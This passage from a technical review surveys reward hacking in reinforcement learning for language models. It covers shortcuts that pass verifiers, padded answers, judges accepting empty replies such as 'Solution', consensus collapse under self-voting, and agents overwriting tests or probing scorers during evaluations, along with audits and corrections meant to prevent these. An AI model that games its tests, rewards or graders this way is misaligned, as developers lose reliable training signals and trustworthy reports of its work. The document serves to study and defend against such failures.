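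Tightening test suites takes a lot of work and doesn't remove every gap. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks, yet Rajan's attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the revised benchmark, with at most one attempt under each of two conditions. Suites can also be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 bug-fixing tasks from a training set and found 1,091 whose tests rejected a fix that AI reviewers considered reasonable, although the reviewers disagreed about 128 of them. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments suggest that consistent false negatives mostly slow learning. But if the tests require details missing from the task description, the policy may almost never earn reward on that task.

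### Rules that only list the answers

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a check that looks exact but doesn't test whether the model has done the task. The model sees descriptions of trains, some of which go east, and must find a rule that explains which ones do, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the model's answer to the same trains and checks the labels, so a response that just lists the eastbound trains ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east") passes without containing a rule.

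To detect this, Helff and colleagues gave the trains and cars new names and applied the same response again. A real rule still works, but a list of old names fails. These are some results for the 250 hardest problems:

| Model | Solved with a rule that survives renaming | Passed only with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% |
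| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |

None of the models trained without RLVR used the shortcut on any of the 1,000 problems. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR never used the shortcut either. The researchers also had to presume which training method OpenAI had used for its models.

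Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, one with the original check and one with the renaming check. With the original check, the training reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

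This is reward hacking that ends in saturation rather than over-optimisation. Listing labels works on every problem, so the theory of universality would predict the contrast with Zhang's result. But the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Instructions

Instruction checkers verify an even smaller part of the task. IFBench (Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds requirements such as "include exactly five numbers" to ordinary requests, and programs check only those requirements. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro received full credit for a response that was little more than five numbers. Model judges rated that response 2.0 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to the same request without the requirement.

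Training makes this worse. Yoon and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 models before and after RLVR. Afterwards, all three met more of the added requirements but gave worse answers to the underlying requests. Other tasks in the same training could have contributed, so the researchers also trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on instruction checks alone, in five configurations. The average score for meeting requirements rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while answer quality fell in every configuration, from an average of 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

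If the true reward is for a useful answer that also meets the requirements, quality alone doesn't settle whether these policies are over-optimised. Two further results suggest that training did make them worse. On prompts where the original policy failed the check and the trained one passed, answer quality fell by an average of 2.05 points, so many of the new successes were poor answers. On three broader instruction-following benchmarks, the trained policies beat the original ones in only 14 of 45 comparisons. The quality ratings are limited by having come from language models, though an answer consisting of five numbers is easy to judge.

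Pyatkin and colleagues had raised concerns about reward hacking and combined the checks with a learned preference model. That restores some incentive to answer the request, but it also reintroduces the kind of learned reward that Gao and colleagues over-optimised.

### Agents that can reach the scorer

A policy that only writes an answer can cheat only by finding a response that the checker scores wrongly. An agent that runs commands may also be able to change the checker or find out how it works. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported such cheating in coding environments used for training. According to Helff and colleagues, agents in such studies typically overwrote tests, deleted the checks inside them, or ended the program before a test could fail.

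More recent reports describe behaviour in evaluations, where the score is not used to train the model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted attempts where the model cheated, and that it did not consider the figures robust. The following month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

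These incidents show that capable agents sometimes try to manipulate the scorer instead of doing the task, but they don't show that earlier training rewarded the same behaviour.

Isolation can help prevent cheating. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, a collection of command-line tasks, Rajan's attacker found cheats that the verifier accepted for only 2 of 62 tasks, and only after reading the verifier. When Rajan asked for attacks on the testing software itself, the only one that worked was a Lean proof that switched off the kernel's type check.

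### Does a stronger policy break a safe verifier?

Stronger models are clearly better at finding errors in checkers when asked to. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found patches that passed the tests but behaved differently for more than twice as many SWE-bench Verified tasks as Claude Sonnet 4. The Lean bugs of 2026 are further evidence, since the kernel had seemed exact enough until people used capable models to attack it. In Helff and colleagues' study, more reasoning also led to more shortcuts. Out of 1,000 problems, GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

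But GPT-5, the most capable model in its family, used the shortcut on four problems, compared with 368 for the smallest model. The low rate of confirmed wrong patches from leading models on DeepSWE also suggests that models that can find an exploit don't necessarily use it. In Countdown-Code, too, models of similar size differed in whether they learned to cheat.

A more capable policy probably finds exploits more easily, but also solves more problems honestly. Training tends to favour the more common of two equally rewarded responses, so on the hardest train problems it would mostly reinforce real rules in a policy like GPT-5 but lists of labels in one like GPT-5 nano.

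That protection weakens when the problems get harder. If developers replace problems that a policy has mastered with ones it usually fails, an exploit may earn most of the reward on the new problems. A verifier that was safe for a weaker policy can therefore become exploitable because the tasks changed, even if the stronger policy is no more likely to exploit it on the same tasks. To separate the effect of harder tasks from that of a stronger policy, researchers would have to train policies of different ability against one verifier, first on the same tasks and then on tasks that each policy finds equally hard.

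## Rubrics, model judges and self-agreement as rewards

No program can check most medical advice, essays or open-ended scientific explanations. For these tasks, developers can have a language model grade each response against a checklist or compare it with a reference answer, or they can reward the policy for agreeing with itself. Most of these rewards have a fixed maximum, like a verifier's reward. But they depend on a language model's judgement, as a preference model's score does, and that judgement may be wrong in the same way on many prompts.

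### Grading against a checklist

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for a good response to one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using reference answers as a guide. A criterion could be essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). GPT-4o-mini then decided whether each response met each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

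r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the grader decides the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has three essential criteria, one important one and one optional one. A response that meets two of the essential criteria and the optional one earns 2.3 out of 4.0, or 0.575. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the correct one, the formula gives an ordinary verifier's reward.

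In another version, which did better overall, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used this version to train Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. They then tested the policy on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
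| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Reference answers helped both with and without a rubric. In the main experiments, rubrics for individual prompts did better than a single generic list of criteria for all prompts.

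However, GPT-4o-mini graded the responses both in training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on both. This is much less of a risk on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric reward beat the plain 1-to-10 score by up to 7% in relative terms.

### Mistaken graders and incomplete rubrics

A policy can exploit a rubric reward if the grader credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important, even when the grader is right about every criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these problems separately. To find grading mistakes, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same responses. To find gaps in the rubrics, they had strong models compare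 responses without seeing a rubric.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 scientific ones. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the grader had just started to credit were rejected by all three panel models.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
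|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | 82.9%, 75.8% | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training (medicine, science) | 10.3%, 19.8% | 4.8%, 5.5% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell | 0.316 and still rising at the end |

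With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the training reward climbed steeply, while the panel's reward rose much less and levelled off. By step 450, the medical policy had lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with preference models. With GPT-OSS-120B as grader, the training reward and the panel's reward rose together.

The share of rejected credits can overstate how much a policy's exploitation has grown. Once a policy stops improving, most new credits must come from mistakes or chance, so the share rises even if the number of mistakes doesn't. The fall on HealthBench is better evidence of over-optimisation, though Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

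They also classified 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion and the panel did not. In 36% of them, the response did only part of what the criterion required. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something on the right topic that did not match the criterion. The proportions were similar across graders and subjects, and hardly changed during training. Mentioning the right topic can earn undeserved credit on almost any prompt, so these mistakes probably have high universality, which would help explain why training with the weaker grader amplified them.

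Policy size made little difference. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the panel initially rejected about 39% of new credits for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points for each.

Gaps in the rubrics caused problems even with the better grader. The panel preferred the trained medical policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The closest result without rubrics was in science with the better grader, where the trained policy won 37.6% of comparisons.

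A likely cause is that it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer can go wrong. In the training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Over the run, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses got longer and made more false claims. This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain a policy with different rubric weights.

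A rubric's maximum score gives no protection here, because a policy that meets only 42.5% of the inclusion criteria can still gain a lot by adding material. The rising HealthBench score doesn't settle the matter either, because 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics is also for including things. (The judges without rubrics were language models too, and may share blind spots.)

A developer without an expensive panel can get some warning from the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and compared the probabilities the policy gave those responses with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. The training reward gave no such warning, because it was highest at or near the end of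 every run.

Other groups have started to study the same problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares the training grader's scores with those of a stronger model from another family, and counts the criteria that only the training grader credits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader so they can see when a policy starts to exploit them. The start of exploitation is hard to detect when a real grader has several biases at once. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

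### Judges that accept empty answers

When a correct answer can be written in many ways, a program that checks answers may reject valid ones. Developers can instead show a language model the question, the reference answer and the response, and ask whether the response is correct. This seems much safer than asking the model to judge quality without a reference, because it only has to compare the response with the reference answer.

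A model judge used as a reward can fail completely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, collapsed. The policy had learned to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking as correct. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply.

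Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty replies, including a blank space, a colon and "Solution" in several languages, on five sets of questions. These are the rates at which some of the judges accepted them:

| Judge | Average | Worst combination of reply and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
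| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| The 7B model, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated responses added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed this. On real responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human markers almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.88 against 0.90. Yet it marked the single word "Solution" correct on 90.5% of grade-school problems. Preference models have the same weakness.

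Because the same word works on almost every prompt, training can amplify it quickly. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B, as a judge, accepted "Solution" for 88.6% of problems. By the u − V rule, training would push the policy towards the word until the policy's pass rate reached about 89%. OpenAI o1 accepted it for 9.9%, so training would push a policy with a pass rate above 10% away from it. The rule is rough, but it suggests that a judge doesn't have to reject every empty reply, as long as real attempts earn reward more often.

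To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentence, labelled them all incorrect, and added them to the 160,000 graded responses. The resulting judge rejected almost every empty reply, including those with wording that was not in the added examples, and still agreed well with human markers. Most of the average improvement in the table came from ordinary fine-tuning on graded responses, but the truncated examples mattered more in the worst cases.

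A low acceptance rate on ten fixed replies is weaker evidence of a judge's reliability than a long training run, because a policy keeps trying new replies. A search for phrases similar to "Thought process:" found "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted on 16.1% of grade-school problems. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

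Hiding the question from the judge helped more. When the 72-billion-parameter judge saw only the response and the reference answer, the share of empty replies it accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions. A judge also often needs the question to assess open-ended answers, so this fix works best on tasks that a program can almost check.

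### Rewarding agreement

A policy can also judge its own responses. It writes several for each question, and those whose final answer matches the most common answer get a reward of 1. *Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this to the questions the policy will be tested on, without using the correct answers.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority vote might help at first. Suppose 45% of a model's attempts are correct, and the correct answer is its most common one on 70% of problems. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the reward drives the probability of the most common answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. If training on one problem didn't affect the others, accuracy could therefore never exceed that of the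 original majority vote.

Real models do exceed it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a TTRL experiment in which the majority of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems before training and 85.2% after. Even the average single answer ended up more accurate than the original majority. (Coin-toss rewards also produced large gains for this model on this benchmark, so voting may not deserve all the credit.)

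This happens because prompts share parameters. Wilson and colleagues found that a prompt's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output at practical batch sizes. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts. They estimate that the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those prompts.

Wrong votes do lasting harm only if they push in a common direction. Let ε be the share of the B prompts in a batch with a wrong majority. Let ρ_g be the average cosine between the gradients that correct labels would give on different prompts, and ρ_e the average cosine between the errors. If a typical error is as large as a typical correct gradient, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, has size R, where

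R² = ε (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

On prompts where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was correct, ρ_g was about 0.022, while ρ_e was close to zero. If 30% of votes are wrong, these values give an R of 0.21 for a batch of 256 prompts and 0.11 for a batch of 1,024. If the errors were as closely aligned as the correct gradients, R would be 0.35 for the smaller batch and 0.31 for the larger one, and no batch size could bring it below 0.30.

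Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged, while flipping the same share by applying one rule to every prompt destroyed it. A learned reward model, which favours certain kinds of response on every prompt, also gave a measurably worse direction than voting. Early in training, then, voting behaves more like a verifier with random errors than like a preference model. It doesn't fully replace true labels, because a policy trained on them still performed better at the end of training.

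### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of training for longer, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 responses to each question, and measured accuracy on three separate mathematics competitions. On two training sets, voting matched the best accuracy reached with true labels. On the third, harder set, DAPO, with 17,398 problems, accuracy rose together under both methods until somewhere between steps 400 and 600. The policy trained on true labels then kept improving slowly, while the one trained by voting collapsed. At its best, the voting policy reached about 75% of the final performance with true labels.

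As accuracy collapsed, agreement and KL divergence both jumped. The policy was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder collapse where the reasoning stays largely orderly but the policy puts a consistent wrong answer in the final box.

Voting rewards the most common answer, so it can reward a constant answer that a fixed verifier would reject on nearly every problem. If 29 of the 32 responses to a hard question all give different answers, three identical ones are enough to win. An answer that the policy repeats across many hard questions can therefore earn reward while it is still fairly rare, and each win makes it more common on the other questions too. This would explain why harder problems led to an earlier collapse, though Shafayat and colleagues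 did not test this mechanism.

Collecting votes once from the original model and freezing them kept training stable, and worked about as well as live voting at its best. With frozen votes, the policy can't get a wrong answer rewarded by repeating it. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse, and performance was still good after three passes. A set of questions with known answers, 1% of the data, was enough to show when to stop training.

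Test-time training avoided this decline for a different reason. It used only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, and the policy soon gave a consistent answer to each. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped and the curve levelled off before the policy had switched to giving the same answer to every question.

Longer runs by other groups mostly failed. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with rewards for the policy's confidence in its own text. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports failures under prolonged training on every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable with voting but collapsed after about 200 steps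 when its own confidence was the reward.

He and colleagues had more success when the policy checked its answers instead of counting how many agreed. This can work on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Accuracy kept improving without the collapse, although they describe the evidence as preliminary.

### What laboratories have said

Guo and colleagues did not use a neural reward model to score final answers or individual reasoning steps when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because they had found that such models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-R1, they used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety briefly at the end of training. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so it did not directly reward or penalise the reasoning.

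DeepSeek could easily adopt this policy for mathematics and code, where it had programs to check the work. The policy doesn't show how long training against a better judge could keep working on tasks without such programs. Other developers have been more willing to use judges. Zhao and colleagues list ByteDance's Seed team among those that have a language model compare responses with reference answers during training. Mahmoud and colleagues say weak graders remain common partly because strong ones are expensive.

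### What makes these rewards last

A reference answer helps but doesn't always prevent collapse. It improved every kind of reward that Gunjal and colleagues tried it with, but the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run had a reference answer for every question. Reference answers seem to protect best when the judge mainly compares the response with them.

Splitting a criterion with several parts into separate ones leaves a grader less room for error, and should remove many of the cases where Mahmoud and colleagues' graders gave full credit for partial work. But it doesn't make the rubric cover qualities it leaves out. A longer list of things to include would not have made the medical answers more accurate or concise, and might have made them longer still.

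The best evidence supports using a more accurate grader, because changing only the grader turned a rise and fall in HealthBench scores into a steady rise. A grader's size is a poor guide to its accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted far more empty replies than the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. Policies of three different sizes also exploited GPT-4o-mini at similar rates. Over-optimisation seems to depend on how often the grader is wrong about the responses the policy is learning to write, and on whether the same mistakes can be exploited on many prompts. The policy must also be unable to change how it is rewarded, as with Shafayat and colleagues' frozen votes.

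None of these runs was long by the standards of training with verifiers. The HealthBench curves for Mahmoud and colleagues' graders end at about step 450, while Khatri and colleagues trained with a verifier for 7,400 steps. On DAPO, training with majority voting was still doing about as well as training with true labels at step 400.

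## Predicting and correcting reward errors

Mahmoud and colleagues found that one of their graders was unsafe by training a policy against it and having a panel of expensive models check the results. Developers would rather know this before training, or at least early enough to stop. Researchers have proposed several repairs for flawed rewards, but most only delay the fall in true reward.

### Auditing a verifier before training

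*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a task in which a program can calculate the true reward of every response. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the login level, which have 124,416 possible combinations. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. Because the rules are a program, the researchers can hold some features fixed, try every combination of the others, and find each minimal set of features that settles the decision.

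The true reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to any such set, with recall R, the share of the best-matching set that the explanation cites:

true reward = 2PR / (P + R)

Explanations also lose some reward if they are too long or state the wrong decision. If three features determine a decision and the explanation cites those three plus five others, P is 3/8, R is 1 and the reward is about 0.55.

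The researchers weakened this exact verifier in seven ways and, before any training, tested each weakened version on prepared explanations of known quality. A verifier's *selection error* is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scoring. A verifier is *optimistic* if its scores are above the true reward on average, and *pessimistic* if they are below it. Ranking matters more than accuracy because the training method subtracts each group's average reward, so overrating every response by the same amount has no effect.

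They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps against each verifier. Before training, the model's true reward on unseen rules was 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from separate runs.

| Training reward | Selection error | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
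| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Stated decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 | Lost signal |
| Exact, with 5% noise | 0.043 | 0.821 | Slight dilution |
| Exact, with 15% noise | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
| Exact, with 30% noise | 0.308 | 0.641 | Dilution |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| One access rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
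| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | No harm |

(The judge's selection error comes from a separate audit on the training rules.)

Padding an answer with extra features is a form of over-optimisation. If a reward depends only on whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, the model isn't penalised for citing more of them. In one run, the proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model cited more features but used fewer words, so a developer watching for long answers would have missed the padding.

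When the reward checked only the stated decision, the model earned the maximum reward almost immediately, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The few remaining updates can still make the model worse. In a later repeat, one such run ended 0.094 below its exact-reward control, about as far below as a run that had learned to pad.

Noise flipped the verifier's record of whether the explanation cited each feature. At a rate of 15%, the verifier misread at least one feature in about 80% of explanations, so this rate isn't comparable with the 15% noise that Plesner and colleagues' models tolerated. The damage also depended on whether the size of the updates was clipped, and without clipping, a run at 15% noise collapsed to 0.083.

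The verifier with a missing rule shows why ranking matters more than accuracy. After training, it underrated the model's explanations by more than 0.3 on average, but it mostly kept them in the right order and did no harm. The language-model judge also made few ranking errors in the audit, and its run ended level with the exact-reward runs. The researchers had informally expected the model to exploit this judge, because its scores started well above the true reward. The evidence on the judge comes from only one run with one judge.

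The researchers also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning how far a run ended below the exact-reward runs:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that produced an update

In ten further runs with different software, and with varied models and numerical precision, the reward that encouraged padding always did some damage, but the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs. The fitted value of β fell from 1.81 to 0.57 for optimistic verifiers and from 0.77 to 0.18 for pessimistic ones. Differences in precision, the number of trained parameters and the amount of training didn't explain the gap. A better starting policy made the damage worse. With a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, raising the initial true reward from 0.672 to 0.764 increased the damage from 0.017 to 0.087.

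So the audit predicts the kind of failure much better than its severity. It also depends on which explanations are prepared for it. The researchers included padded ones, so the audit could detect rewards that favour padding, but an exploit that nobody thought to include would leave the selection error unchanged. Most tasks also lack an exact oracle, so people would have to rank the test responses. Even the exact reward did not expose padding on real access rules. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest average score of the models compared, because heavy citation scores well on those rules.

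### Searching for accepted errors

Software engineers look for bugs by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program many awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, June 2026) applies this to verifiers. Ray's program alters answers in known ways, for example by adding a contradictory second answer or printing the expected output instead of computing it. It then runs each altered answer through the verifier under test and a stricter one. Any wrong answer that only the verifier under test accepts points to a bug.

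Ray first tried this on verifiers with deliberate bugs. They accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. When Ray added the checks one at a time, requiring a marked final answer cut the number of wrong mathematics answers accepted from 100 out of 120 to 28. For tool calls, checking the values passed to the tool as well as the field names helped most.

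The tests of existing software are more informative. Math-Verify, one of the programs that marked answers in Khatri and colleagues' runs, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the developer asked for. A stricter checker accepted none of them but could read fewer answer formats. A third program accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Accepting few wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is reliable unless it also accepts correct ones.

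Ray used simple optimisers that choose among prepared answer templates, rather than training a language model. With the buggy mathematics verifier, one optimiser reached a reward of 0.967 with 15% of its answers correct. But many of the templates were already exploits, so the experiment shows that optimisers favour wrong answers the verifier accepts once these are available, whereas a real policy has to write them first. A developer with a long list of bugs should probably start with those that can be exploited on many prompts, because training amplifies shared errors most easily.

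### What the training record cannot reveal

Exploits that survive these tests may appear during training, and the verifier's rewards won't reveal them. Moya and colleagues showed that the complete training record would look the same if every accepted response were correct.

Suppose a policy writes two kinds of program, A and B, and the verifier accepts and rewards both. The developer knows that one kind is wrong but not which, and the record is the same whichever kind is wrong. A monitor that flags B is right only if B is the wrong kind. A monitor that decides by coin toss has an error rate of 50% in either case. In general, for any monitor and any accepted response, the record cannot rule out a case in which the monitor mislabels that response at least half the time.

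A developer might not need to identify every error, as long as training makes errors rarer without making correct responses rarer too. Moya and colleagues call this *selective control*, but because of the same swap, no method that uses only the record can guarantee it, however long the developer collects data. An adjustment that makes B rarer while preserving A works if B is wrong, but if A is wrong, it makes correct programs rarer and preserves the errors.

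Developers can still find useful clues to reward errors, even though these theorems rule out guarantees. The theorems allow for any accepted response being wrong, but real developers know more than that. For example, a developer who knows that editing the test file is cheating can search for it. The warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues found in the policy's probabilities also worked in all their runs, though nothing in the rewards guarantees that it would work elsewhere.

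### Correcting with audited labels

To get a guarantee, the developer needs some labels from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues take these from trusted audits of accepted responses. Their method, *projected audit correction*, works as follows:

1. Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises the verifier's acceptance rate fastest. Ordinary training follows g.
2. Use the audits to estimate h, the direction that makes accepted errors more likely fastest.
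3. Moving against h reduces errors, but it can also reduce correct responses, because both depend on the same parameters. So remove the part of h that lies along g, leaving h⊥ = h − (h·g/|g|²)g.
4. Follow g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Since h⊥ is perpendicular to g, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. If the verifier accepts every correct response, acceptance is the sum of correct responses and accepted errors, so slowing the growth of accepted errors speeds up the growth of correct responses by the same amount. For example, suppose acceptance is rising by 1 point per step, with 0.6 points from accepted errors and 0.4 from correct responses. If the correction makes accepted errors fall by 0.2 points per step instead, correct responses must rise by 1.2.

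Training may still push towards errors. If D is an upper limit on that push and κ measures how effective the correction is, the hacked share q obeys

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

The initial hacked share decays exponentially, leaving at most D/4λκ. The proof requires that audits cover every accepted error the policy might write and that the correction stay effective throughout training.

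Auditing only some of the responses can be enough. In the digit-replacement task described earlier, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% of test responses correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The correction eliminated the fall in true reward in this experiment. But the model had only half a billion parameters, the audits were never wrong, and a single trick, copying a hint, worked on every prompt, so each audit provided information about all the other prompts. Errors specific to one prompt would probably need many more audits.

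Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would take many trusted checks in a long run. If the verifier had accepted half of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses, the audit would have required about 660,000 checks. Auditing a smaller share makes the correction noisier, because the method weights each error found by the inverse of its chance of being audited. At an audit rate of 1%, each error found counts 100 times.

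Detecting a problem takes far fewer labels. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, labelling a random sample of 400 accepted responses would estimate that share to within about 2 percentage points. Doing this for 20 saved versions of the policy would take 8,000 labels. The developer could then stop at the best version, or repair the verifier if the sampled errors share a cause.

### Fresh labels for a learned reward

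When the reward is a learned preference model, the developer can replace it as the policy changes. People compare the current policy's responses, and the developer trains a new reward model on their choices, then continues training the policy. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate how much this would help.

Suppose training covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. By the formula, each round gains

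(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

and all k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The first term is the gain from a single reward model over the same distance, so fresh labels over k rounds add βd log k. With the illustrative values used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain from a single reward model falls back to zero at d = 12.2, while four rounds over the same distance raise the gold score by 6.8 standard deviations. Four rounds also move the peak gain from d = 4.5 to d = 17.9 and make it four times as high.

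With a fixed number of relabelling rounds, true reward still peaks and then falls, but later. To prevent the fall, the developer would have to collect new labels before each round reaches its peak, for as long as training continues. Relabelling also leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't recover what the policy loses to ordinary noise in the reward.

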